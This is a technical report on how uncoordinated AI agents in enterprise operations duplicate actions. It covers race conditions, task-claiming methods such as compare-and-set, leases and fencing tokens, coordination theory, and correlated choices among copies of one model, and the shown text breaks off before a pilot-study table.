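# Decentralised AI agents in enterprise operations: how uncoordinated responses to one signal add up

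## Agents that share data and have no central controller

A decentralised fleet of AI agents is a group of programs that read shared or local data and decide for themselves what to do, with no central component to assign the work. Firms can use such fleets to keep enough computing capacity online, reorder stock, respond to incidents, set prices and answer customers. Ant colonies and markets also have no central controller. They mostly work, but they sometimes go wrong in a way that no single member chose, as when ants follow one another's trails in a closed circle. A fleet of agents can go wrong in the same way. If ten agents detect the same shortage and each takes a sensible step to fix it, the firm ends up with ten fixes when it needed one.

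An *agent* here is a program that reads data, decides and acts without step-by-step human instruction. Most agents now run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions such as a database query or an order for more servers. The *shared state* is the record the agents have in common, such as a dashboard, a database, a task board or a message log. A *signal* is a change in the data that prompts agents to act, such as a backlog starting to grow.

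In a typical cycle, an operations agent reads the shared state, such as a dashboard showing that demand exceeds capacity, decides how large a correction to make, and starts new servers. It then has to wait, because a new server needs time to start up and take on traffic. Until then, the dashboard still shows the old shortage.

Engineers have built that wait into much simpler software than language-model agents. Amazon's cloud service can add and remove servers automatically under rules that the customer sets. AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* explains that if a simple rule calls for two more servers, the service launches two and then makes no further changes under such rules until a "cooldown period" ends, so that it does not launch more before the effect of the first two is visible. An agent that skips the wait mistakes the shortage it is already correcting for a new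 one and corrects again. But an agent's cooldown covers only its own last action, so it does not account for what nine other agents did in the same minute.

### With and without an orchestrator

An *orchestrator* is a central component that assigns work to agents and controls what information each one receives. If ten operations agents have an orchestrator, a signal that capacity is short reaches the orchestrator first. It assigns the job to one agent or splits it among several, and the others may never receive the signal. In a decentralised fleet, every agent reads the signal directly and decides separately how to respond.

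Agents share data in many orchestrated systems as well as in decentralised ones. The two designs differ in who decides which agent acts on what. *Bridging Search and CRM* (2026) describes a product-research system for winning back customers, in which each sub-agent writes its output to a shared state for the next sub-agents to use. A central supervisor calls the sub-agents and controls the order of the work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for programming tasks that has a shared record and a task queue but no main agent. The first agent to start up proposes an initial split of the work. After that, any agent can add a task to the queue or claim an open one.

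*From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes a central orchestrator as a single point of failure and a potential bottleneck. It contrasts this with "swarm" designs, where a pool of agents with overlapping abilities listens to a task broadcast. This removes the bottleneck, but it also means that one broadcast can set off several agents at once.

People use the word "swarm" for both kinds of group, so it is a poor guide to which kind is meant. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes a proof of concept that the UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs ran in January and February 2025. Its swarm had three specialist agents that analysed farming policy documents: one judged the clarity of the writing, one looked for missing information, and one flagged vague language. All three shared the full conversation history. A central orchestrator chose which of them to engage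 based on how the discussion was going, and a human reviewer approved the result or sent it back. The department also capped the number of tool calls (requests from an agent to other software) to prevent runaway execution. By the definitions here, this is an orchestrated group with a shared state, and it is fairly tightly controlled.

Strands Agents' *Swarm Multi-Agent Pattern*, the documentation of a software toolkit, uses "swarm" in the other sense, for a team of agents that hand a task to one another "without central control". The agent that currently holds the task decides who gets it next. The older scientific meaning is stricter than either, and requires many simple units that produce complex behaviour without a leader. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) compared language-model swarms with these classical ones. A language model is hardly a simple unit, and the paper's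 language-model version of Boids, a standard flocking simulation, needed roughly 300 times the computing time of the original. Because the word has several meanings, a firm that buys a "swarm" still has to check whether anything in it assigns the work.

### What firms run today

Use of agents is growing, mainly in big companies. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

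The best evidence of what the agents do covers incidents and customer requests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*. One team used an agent to help software engineers sort incidents by urgency, another to support sales staff in customer care, and a third for infrastructure maintenance. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on usage data from its own data platform, lists predictive maintenance, the routing of customer enquiries and order processing among the 15 most common uses of AI in general. Stock control, pricing and computing capacity are not on that list, although those are the jobs where the actions of several agents most clearly add up.

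Few deployments are probably decentralised, at least by design. None of the studies described here counts decentralised operations fleets directly, but the partial evidence available suggests they are uncommon.

Pan and colleagues' study comes closest to production systems. In 16 of their 20 cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in. The data date from April to November 2025 and came partly through the professional networks of the researchers, who warn against treating the shares as fixed estimates of prevalence. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 conference talks by practitioners and reports that many systems rely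 on a supervisor that allocates and checks tasks. In large deployments, the review found a central control plane, a layer of software that enforces common policies and manages the shared state. It also found swarms but gives no counts.

Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 publicly available agent projects as they stood in March 2026. Of these, 21 support only a single agent. Wei classed four of the other 49 as swarms and five as event-driven, meaning that agents react to events without central orchestration. Together, these nine are just under one in five of the 49. In the remaining 40, a parent agent or a fixed pipeline assigns the work. These counts describe software designs, however, and a firm can still run a dozen separate copies of an orchestrated product against the same database.

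The Databricks figures, apparently the strongest evidence for orchestration, are weaker than they seem. The company's Supervisor Agent, an orchestrator, accounted for 37% of the use of its agent-building product in October 2025, three months after launch, and Databricks reports that use of multi-agent systems grew by 327% in four months. But the product offers four types of agent, of which only the supervisor coordinates others, so customers could not have chosen a decentralised fleet.

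A firm can also end up with a decentralised fleet of agents without planning one. In a survey by Salesforce, organisations used 12 agents on average, and half of all agents worked on their own rather than in a multi-agent system. According to Computer Weekly, the survey ran in October and November 2025 and covered 1,050 IT professionals in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Salesforce has an interest in the finding because it sells software for connecting such agents. Agents that work on their own add to the problem described in this report only if they act on the same signal and the same resource as others.

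A firm that uses orchestrators can still lack a central controller if it has several of them. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports from survey data that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once. Each platform may coordinate its own agents, but unless the firm has a controller above all three, the platforms together behave like a small decentralised fleet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a similar pattern, in which departments each put their own agents into the same environment.

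Human approval is a partial safeguard, since a person who receives ten near-identical requests in a row may well question them. Firms differ on how much of it to give up. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed some changes to live systems on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July.

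### The amplified response

An *amplified response* is a total response much larger than the signal warranted, made up of individually reasonable actions. It differs from a chain error, where one agent misreads a figure and the next agents build on the mistake. An investigator can trace a chain error through the log to the step that was wrong, but may find nothing wrong with any individual decision in an amplified response. It also differs from mixed motives, where agents' goals clash, such as when a sales agent orders more stock while a finance agent cuts the orders to save cash. Agents with the same goal can still produce an amplified response. Reid and colleagues treat both chain errors and mixed motives as failure modes in their own right.

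An amplified response needs three conditions:

1. The agents see the same signal.
2. Their actions add up.
3. No agent allows for what the others are doing.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the excess shrinks or disappears. If only one agent sees the shortage, only one responds. If ten agents each set capacity to 600 units, the firm ends up with 600 units, but if each adds 100 units, it ends up with 1,000 extra. If each agent can see that another has already taken the job, it can leave the job alone. The system of Mao and colleagues shows every agent the status of its peers, and in the Strands design one agent holds the task at a time and can see which agents worked on it before. Neither system fully meets the last condition, even though neither has an orchestrator in charge of the work, so decentralisation makes an amplified response possible but not inevitable.

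In a small example, ten agents watch a dashboard that shows a shortage of 100 units of capacity. Each agent can order more capacity but cannot see what the others have ordered, and there is no orchestrator. A step is one cycle of reading, deciding and acting.

There are N agents, here 10, and each corrects a share k of the observed gap in one step. An agent that orders all 100 missing units has k = 1, and an agent that orders 10 has k = 0.1. The *combined gain*, K = Nk, is the share of the gap that all the agents together correct in one step.

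| Each agent's share, k | Each agent adds | Combined gain, K | All ten add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 units too many |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 400 units too many |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | gap closed exactly |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 | half the gap remains |

The top row shows an easy mistake to make. An agent working alone should close the whole gap, so a developer who tests only one agent will see k = 1 and be satisfied. If the firm then installs nine more copies, each agent still has k = 1, but K rises from 1 to 10. A correctly tuned fleet can have the same problem as it grows. With k = 0.1, ten agents together add exactly what is missing, but twenty add twice that amount.

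The last quantity is the *delay*, d, the number of steps by which an agent's data lags behind reality. Agents see the current gap when d = 0. If d = 3, the dashboard keeps showing a shortage of 100 units for three steps after the agents have closed it. Even a fleet with K = 1, whose first correction was exactly the right size, will then order another 100 units at each of those three steps unless its agents wait.

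## How one signal produces duplicate actions, and how agents can claim work

Agents can order too much capacity even when their dashboard is never out of date. Suppose a firm has 400 units of computing capacity and needs 500, and every order appears on the dashboard immediately (d = 0). Ten agents read the dashboard at 09:00:00 and spend about half a minute deciding. The first orders 100 units at 09:00:25, which closes the gap. The other nine do not check the dashboard again, and by 09:00:40 each has also ordered 100 units. Capacity rises to 1,400, which is 900 more than the firm needs.

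Programmers call this a *race condition*: the outcome depends on the order in which the steps of several programs happen to fall.

### The gap between reading and acting

All software that reads and then acts has a gap between the two steps, which is very short in an ordinary program but long in a language-model agent. As Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026), an agent reasons for seconds or minutes while the tools it calls run in milliseconds, so other agents can change the shared state several times before it acts. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *CoAgent*. A value that an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, the running text from which the model works. Unless something makes the agent read again, it treats the old value as current for the rest of the task.

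The size of the excess depends on how long the gap between reading and acting is relative to the time between readings. Suppose the ten agents each read once a minute, six seconds apart, instead of all at once. If an agent takes 25 seconds to get from reading to ordering, five agents (at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 seconds) have read the shortage before the first order lands, and the firm gets 500 units instead of 100. Scripts that took a twentieth of a second would place only one order, because it would land before the next script read. In general, with a gap of W seconds and readings s seconds apart, the number of agents that act is W/s, rounded up, to a maximum of N. An agent that takes longer to decide is therefore more likely to duplicate another agent's work.

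An agent can check again just before it acts. This takes little extra work and should remove most duplicates, because it cuts the time between checking and ordering from half a minute to an instant. Two agents that check again at the same instant will still both order.

Lyu and colleagues measured a related race on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many servers. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version, and agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a "canary" for one of the three, a trial copy that would later take a small share of live traffic. A listed the services at the start, before the canary existed. B read the service's version at 4.5 seconds and created a canary with the same version at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the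 canary was left on the bad version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up on the good version. The two agents never changed the same object, so a rule giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the error.

Across ten such test cases, pairs of agents with no coordination reached an acceptable result in only 13% of trials. The researchers built every case to contain a conflict, so the figure doesn't show how often agents conflict in ordinary work. They also argue that a stronger model would have acted the same way in the canary case, because each step was correct when the agent took it. That may be slightly overstated, since Agent A's closing check listed the new canary and A dismissed it as outside its task.

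### Actions that are safe to repeat

Whether a duplicate does harm depends on the action. An *idempotent* action, such as "Set capacity to 500", has the same effect whether agents do it once or many times. Actions such as "Add 100 units", issuing a refund or placing an order with a supplier are additive, so each repeat adds to the effect. Lyu and colleagues note that a single agent cannot tell the two kinds apart, because both work correctly the first time.

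Firms can often make an additive action idempotent, for example by having agents set a target instead of adding an amount. This suits agents that respond to the same need, but otherwise one agent can overwrite another's change. Suppose agents A and B both read a capacity of 400. A finds that web traffic needs 100 more units, and B finds that the nightly accounts need 50 more. A sets capacity to 500, and a second later B sets it to 450, which wipes out A's increase. Yang and colleagues list this *lost update* among the standard failures of agents that share state. Adding amounts works better for agents that respond to different needs, and here it would have brought capacity to the correct 550.

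The other way to prevent duplicates is to label the action. A refund request can carry the number of the customer's order, and the payment software can refuse a second refund with the same number. The label has to come from the signal, because if each agent made up its own, ten agents would produce ten labels and the payment software would process them as ten different refunds. A capacity shortage has no existing number, so the monitoring software would have to create an incident number when it first detects the shortage, and every agent would have to copy that number into its order for more capacity.

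### When exactly one agent should act

Some jobs, such as phoning a customer about a fault, need exactly one agent. Suppose ten identical agents see the fault, cannot communicate, and have no labels to tell them apart. If they all follow the same fixed rule, either all ten phone or none does. The best they can do is each decide at random whether to phone.

If each of N agents acts independently with probability p, the probability that exactly one acts is Np(1−p)^(N−1). This is highest at p = 1/N, where it equals (1−1/N)^(N−1). As N grows, this maximum falls towards 1/e, or about 37%.

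| Agents, N | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Several act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Even with the best choice of p, ten agents get it wrong about six times in ten. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the chance that nobody phones from 35% to 3%, but it raises the chance that several do to 85%.

The agents do much better if they can see after each round whether anyone acted, because they can then try again until someone has. With p = 1/10, they need about 1.5 rounds on average, and exactly one agent acts in 59% of cases. Lowering p to 1/100 raises that share to 96% but takes ten or eleven rounds on average. The longer wait may be worthwhile for a non-urgent job.

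A rule fixed in advance works better still. If agent 7 handles every fault whose number ends in 7, exactly one agent acts each time and the agents exchange no messages. But no agent acts on those faults if agent 7 is down. The random method also assumes that the agents choose independently, and copies of one language model may well not do so.

These calculations assume that the agents pick p to suit the group. The outcome can be worse if each agent also weighs what it would lose by acting, a problem that game theorists call the *volunteer's dilemma*. Every agent gains b if at least one of them acts, but an agent that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. The loss might be part of the agent's spending allowance, or a mark against it if the change fails. Each agent therefore does better if another one acts instead.

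In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent waits with a probability q that makes it indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting brings b − c for certain. Waiting brings b unless all the others wait too, so it is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)). Setting the two equal gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), which rises as agents are added. If c is a tenth of b, two agents leave the job undone 1% of the time, and ten agents about 8% of the time.

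There is a little evidence of this from practice. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes experiments in early 2026 at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Agents of equal status chose their own tasks from a shared file. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this behaviour, but Lin gives no counts, and a single agent with a free choice of tasks might also pick the easy ones.

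### Which actions need no agreement

Agents do not always have to coordinate, and computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly when they must. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the main result with two problems that look almost the same.

The first problem is deadlock, where one program waits for a second, which is itself waiting for the first. Each machine in a network has a record of only some of the waiting programs, so the machines share their records. Once any machine finds a closed loop of waiting programs, it can declare a deadlock, because no later information can undo the loop. The second problem is garbage collection, the deletion of stored objects that nothing refers to any more. A machine with no record of a reference to an object must check with every other machine before it can safely delete the object, because any of them may hold a reference to it.

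A program is *monotonic* if more input can only add to its output, so that P(S) ⊆ P(T) whenever S ⊆ T. Deadlock detection is monotonic and garbage collection is not. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") holds that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic.

So agents in a fleet can safely add findings to a shared list of faults, in any order and without consulting one another. "Server 12 has failed" stays on the list whatever else arrives. But "server 12 has failed and nobody is dealing with it" depends on the absence of a response, so one more message can overturn it. Each of the ten agents that ordered 100 units had in effect drawn the same kind of conclusion, that nobody else was placing the order.

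The original proof of CALM covered only a restricted class of programs. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends it to a much wider class and identifies the purpose of coordination as enforcing commitments, which are decisions that permanently rule out an outcome. The paper's example is the choice between two candidates for leader. Giving a task to one of several agents is also a commitment, because agent 7 cannot have the task once agent 3 has it. The agents have to coordinate to decide who gets it, unless the firm has fixed the answer beforehand, as in the rule about last digits.

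Limits on money and stock need a slightly different test. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) starts from an *invariant*, a rule that the data must always satisfy. Suppose customer-service agents may together refund up to £1,000 a day and have refunded £800 so far. Agent A approves £150, bringing the total by its own count to £950. At the same moment, agent B approves £120 and counts £920. Both totals are within the limit, but when the database combines the two refunds, the total is £1,070.

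A set of actions is *invariant confluent* if this can never happen: whenever two valid states have grown from the same starting point, merging them gives a valid state too. Bailis and colleagues proved that agents can keep a rule without coordinating, while still answering every request and ending up with the same data, exactly when the actions are invariant confluent with respect to that rule. The answer depends on the rule and the action together, as their results show when applied to a fleet:

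| Rule | Action | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Total refunds stay below a limit | Issue a refund | No |
| Capacity stays above a minimum | Add servers | Yes |
| Capacity stays above a minimum | Remove servers | No |
| Every ticket number is unique | Choose a particular number | No |
| Every ticket number is unique | Take any free number from the agent's own range | Yes |

The case in the third row could shut down a service. If two servers are running and at least one must stay up, two agents can each switch off a different server, believing the other server will stay up.

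A firm can use the approach in the last row to get round the refund problem. If it divides the remaining £200 into ten allowances of £20, no combination of decisions can break the limit. However, an agent handling a £150 claim then has to ask for more, even though the fleet has the money. The guarantee also covers only rules that someone has written down. A limit on total refunds will not stop ten agents from each refunding the same customer, as long as the total stays within the limit.

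Database engineers avoid coordination because it is slow. Bailis and colleagues estimate that servers in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on every change spend 83 milliseconds on each one, which limits them to about 12 changes a second. That delay is negligible for an agent that takes half a minute to decide. Checking who has a task therefore slows a fleet far less than making other agents wait while one of them reasons.

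Sometimes it is better to let a conflict happen and fix it afterwards. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a retailer that sells an item it turns out not to have, then apologises and sends a coupon. An agent can likewise correct excess capacity by releasing the surplus servers. But Lyu and colleagues name payments and emails to outsiders as actions that software cannot reverse, so agents need to coordinate before taking those.

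### How an agent claims a task

A claim has to combine looking and taking in a single step, and the usual tool for this is *compare-and-set*. It is an instruction to a database to change a value only if the value is still what the sender expects. Suppose the record for incident 41 has an empty "owner" field:

1. All ten agents read the record and find the field empty.
2. Each sends the same instruction, with its own name in it: if the owner is still empty, make it me.
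3. The database handles the instructions one at a time. It carries out the first and refuses the other nine, because the field is no longer empty.
4. The nine refused agents read the name of the owner and move on.

No orchestrator chose the winner, so the fleet is still decentralised in the sense used here, but it now depends on the database to order the claims. If that database runs on several machines, those machines have to agree on the order.

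The check also has to cover the right record. Khan's *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a coordination system for language-model agents, defines the race as two agents reading the same version of a record and then both saving changes based on it without reading it again. Khan reports no corruptions in 884,110 saved changes. But ten agents that each create a *new* order have not changed the same record, so a version check on the orders finds no conflict. A version check would find one only if all ten agents first had to claim incident 41. Such systems can also miss what an agent has read. According to Lyu and colleagues, S-Bus could not observe 74% of the reads in one set of programming tasks.

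An agent can claim a task before it starts reasoning, or it can do the work first and have the database check for conflicts when it saves. If ten agents respond to one incident and the check comes at the end, all ten reason about it and nine discard their work. Claiming first frees the other nine immediately. The choice is harder when a task touches many records. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, agents that locked everything they read or changed got stuck waiting for each other 0.81 times per trial and finished only 4% faster than agents working one at a time. Agents that checked at the end and restarted after a conflict were 7% slower than agents working one at a time and used 83% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The researchers' own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets it repair only the affected part. That system was 1.4 times as fast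 as agents working one at a time, with correctness about 5% lower.

A plain claim lasts until its holder gives it up, which is a problem if the holder crashes. Lin reports that agents at Cursor held locks too long, failed to release them, or crashed while holding them. Some updated the shared file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting. Cursor's experience supports Yang and colleagues' argument that the software around the agents should manage claims, since handling locks correctly demands a lot from a language model.

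A *lease* is a claim that expires after a set time, so a crashed agent blocks a task only until then. But a slow agent can still act after its lease expires, as Kleppmann (2016) shows in an essay on locks in distributed systems. In a fleet, for example, agent A might take a five-minute lease at 09:00 and then stall. The lease expires at 09:05, agent B takes a new one, and B makes its change at 09:06. At 09:07 A resumes without detecting that its lease has expired, and makes its change as well. Having A check the time first does not solve this, because A can stall between the check and the change, or the network can delay its message. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages took about 90 seconds to arrive.

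A longer lease makes this rarer but leaves a crashed agent's task idle for longer. Many systems use a short lease that the holder must keep renewing, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem either. In an example from the documentation of Hazelcast, a data-storage product, a paused program misses its renewals and loses its lock without detecting the loss.

As a remedy, Kleppmann recommends a *fencing token*, a number that goes up each time anyone obtains the lease. Hazelcast has built fencing tokens into its locks. In Kleppmann's example, the first holder gets 33 and the second gets 34, and each sends its number with every change. The storage server records the highest number it has accepted, so once it has accepted a change with 34, it rejects the late one with 33. A late write by a delayed program also contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025.

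Fencing has two limits that matter for agents. First, the system that carries out the action must check the token, and an outside payment provider or supplier might not do so. Second, fencing rejects a late change only if a newer one has already arrived. If A wakes at 09:05:30, before B has acted, the server accepts A's change and then B's. This is harmless if both set capacity to 500, because B's setting replaces A's, but if both order 100 units, the firm gets 200. Actions that add up, such as orders, therefore need the incident label as well as the token.

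Not every task needs these safeguards. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. If two agents write the same incident summary, the firm wastes a few pence, so a simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough, but refunds need the stricter kind.

### Sixteen agents and one compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini describes how 16 agents running the company's Claude models wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents had no orchestrator and claimed their own work. Apart from the code and notes they shared, they communicated only through the task locks. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux.

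To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file with the task's name into a shared folder and deleted the file when the work was done. The agents shared their files through git, a program that tracks changes to code. Git refuses an upload if someone else has uploaded since the sender last fetched the files, so an upload works as a compare-and-set. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to pick another. Carlini mentions no expiry time for these claims.

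This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one very large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have.

Carlini does not explain why the locks failed to prevent this. A plausible reason is that the locks covered task names, and nothing made two agents give the same bug the same name. An agent may also need to work for some time before it can identify the bug, and by then it has already claimed something else. Operations agents face the same difficulty when one fault sets off several alarms. Ten agents can each hold a valid claim on a different alarm and all restart the same database.

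Anthropic has since added a similar claim system to its programming tool Claude Code, but with a lead agent in charge. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead creates the tasks and the other agents can claim them from a shared list. File locks ensure that only one agent gets a task when several try to claim it at once. The documentation recommends using a single session when several agents would otherwise edit the same file.

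Carlini solved this problem for the kernel with a new test program that compiled most of the files with GCC, a compiler known to work, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection. Different agents now ran into different bugs in different files, so they could work in parallel again.

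## Why similar agents make the same choice at the same time

If ten agents each phone a customer with probability 1/10, they make one call on average. The chance of exactly one call is 39%, provided each agent decides independently. If all ten always make the same choice, the average is still one call, but the customer never gets the intended single call. There is a 90% chance that nobody phones and a 10% chance that all ten do.

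The correlation ρ measures this, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for identical ones. Suppose N agents each act with probability p, and A is the number that act. If they choose independently, the variance of A is Np(1−p). Correlation adds a covariance of ρp(1−p) for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of agents, which gives

Var(A) = Np(1−p)(1 + (N−1)ρ).

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far A typically strays from its average. For 100 agents with p = 0.5, the average is 50:

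| Correlation, ρ | How often two agents agree | Standard deviation of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 12 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 23 |
| 1 | 100% | 50 |

A correlation of 0.2 is hard to notice in any two agents, because they agree 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a fleet of 100, it multiplies the variance of the total number of requests by 20.8. If the firm can serve 60 requests at once, independent agents exceed that limit about 2% of the time. Agents with a correlation of 0.2 exceed it roughly a third of the time, depending on how their choices are linked.

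If agents' choices are correlated, a bigger fleet does little to reduce the variation in how many act. With 10,000 independent agents, the number that act typically differs from the average by 0.5% of the fleet. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between their choices, it differs by 22%, barely less than for 100 agents with the same correlation.

Agents in one firm may make correlated choices because they run on the same model, follow the same prompt (the firm's written instructions), read the same history, or see one another's actions.

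### Copies of one model

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measures how often two copies of a model give the same answer. The researchers asked 16 language models and 301 people to name, for example, any city, colour or month. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner or for differing from one.

| Task | Two people agree | Two copies of one model agree | Two different models agree |
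|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

An operations agent that has to move a job to "any free server" faces a task similar to the one in the top row. If copies of that agent behave as these models did, they will often pick the same server.

The models interpreted the task correctly. When they had to differ, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure, but two copies that both look for an obscure city can pick the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Agreement varied widely by model. When they should have differed, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier.

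Newer models may do better, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single-round games without communicating, and told each copy that its counterpart ran on the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 marking the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In games that reward players for choosing differently from each other, several small open-weight models (which anyone can download) scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model, scored at least 0.86.

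Two copies in identical positions could not do that well. Their answers would come from the same distribution, so they would clash at least as often as two players choosing at random. Something must have differed between them, most likely that one was queried as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. If so, a firm could make its agents clash much less often by giving each one a number and a rule for using it. For example, agent 7 could handle faults ending in 7.

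The results were worse in games with four to six agents, where Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the open-weight models, to save money. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of these models fell below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game.

### The El Farol problem

Shared history can also make agents alike. The classic example is the El Farol bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes the problem in terms of a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if it is not too full. Each week, people decide separately whether to go, knowing only how many went in earlier weeks.

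A forecast that everyone uses will be wrong, because if all expect a quiet night they all go and pack the bar, and if all expect a crowd they stay home and leave it empty. In Arthur's model, each person keeps several rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week", and follows whichever has worked best lately. Attendance then swings widely around the limit. Because people use different rules, the group doesn't fall into a cycle of full and empty nights.

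Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave this problem to language models. In each of 43 runs, three or four agents played 30 to 100 rounds, deciding each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply one or two. They knew the capacity and the size of the group, saw the total requests for each of the last five to ten rounds, and could not communicate. An agent scored +1 if it made a request and the total stayed within capacity, or if it made no request and the total exceeded capacity. Otherwise it scored −1.

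In the baseline, each agent independently makes a request with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so average demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, that probability is 50%. The resource overloads when three or four agents make a request, which happens in 5 of 16 cases, or 31.25%. The smaller language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%.

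Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models find the same patterns in the history and so act together. They admit that the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. The runs also differed in group size, capacity, personality prompts and added randomness, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the two percentages.

Correlation cannot fully explain the overload. An overloaded round has at least three requests, so overload in 72.5% of rounds means an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round, which is above the capacity of two. The larger models therefore made requests too often, whether or not they made them together.

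The scoring encouraged this. If four independent agents each play for their own score, in the symmetric equilibrium each makes a request with probability 0.65, and the resource overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often. The 31% baseline is a sensible target for a firm, but the scoring didn't reward the agents for reaching it.

The personality prompts had an even larger effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, agents with an "optimist" prompt overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds. "Risk-averse" agents did so in 25%, about the same as the random baseline for that game. Yet the agents' choices within each group were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. A shared prompt can therefore overload a resource by making every agent too likely to use it, and a firm that measures only ρ would miss this.

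### When everyone has the better model

The *minority game*, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, is a simpler version of the bar problem. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win. The players could represent different firms' agents choosing between two cloud regions, where the less busy region is faster.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses the game to study what a better model is worth once many players have it. A share f of the players are "frontier" agents, which run a strong model, and the rest are "secondary" agents, which run a weaker one.

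Suppose recent results make the secondary agents lean towards A, so that each picks A with probability ½ + ε. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. A secondary agent then contributes 2ε on average. A frontier agent detects the lean and picks B with probability q, so it contributes −(2q − 1). The average vote per player is

2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While this is positive, A is the crowded side and the frontier agents win by picking B. As f rises, the average vote falls, and it reaches zero at

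f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Once more than a quarter of the players have the better model, the frontier agents themselves make B the crowded side.

Beyond f*, the outcome depends on how the frontier agents treat one another. If they *herd*, each keeps picking B as if no other agent had thought of it, and their advantage turns into a loss. If they *share*, just enough of them pick B to fill the winning side, and they keep an average advantage of 2ε/f over the secondary agents. In a large population with f = 0.5 and the same ε and q, frontier agents score 0.8 points per round less than secondary agents if they herd and 0.4 more if they share.

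Chong and colleagues then ran a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the secondary one. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own record. The table shows how far the frontier agents were ahead, in points per round:

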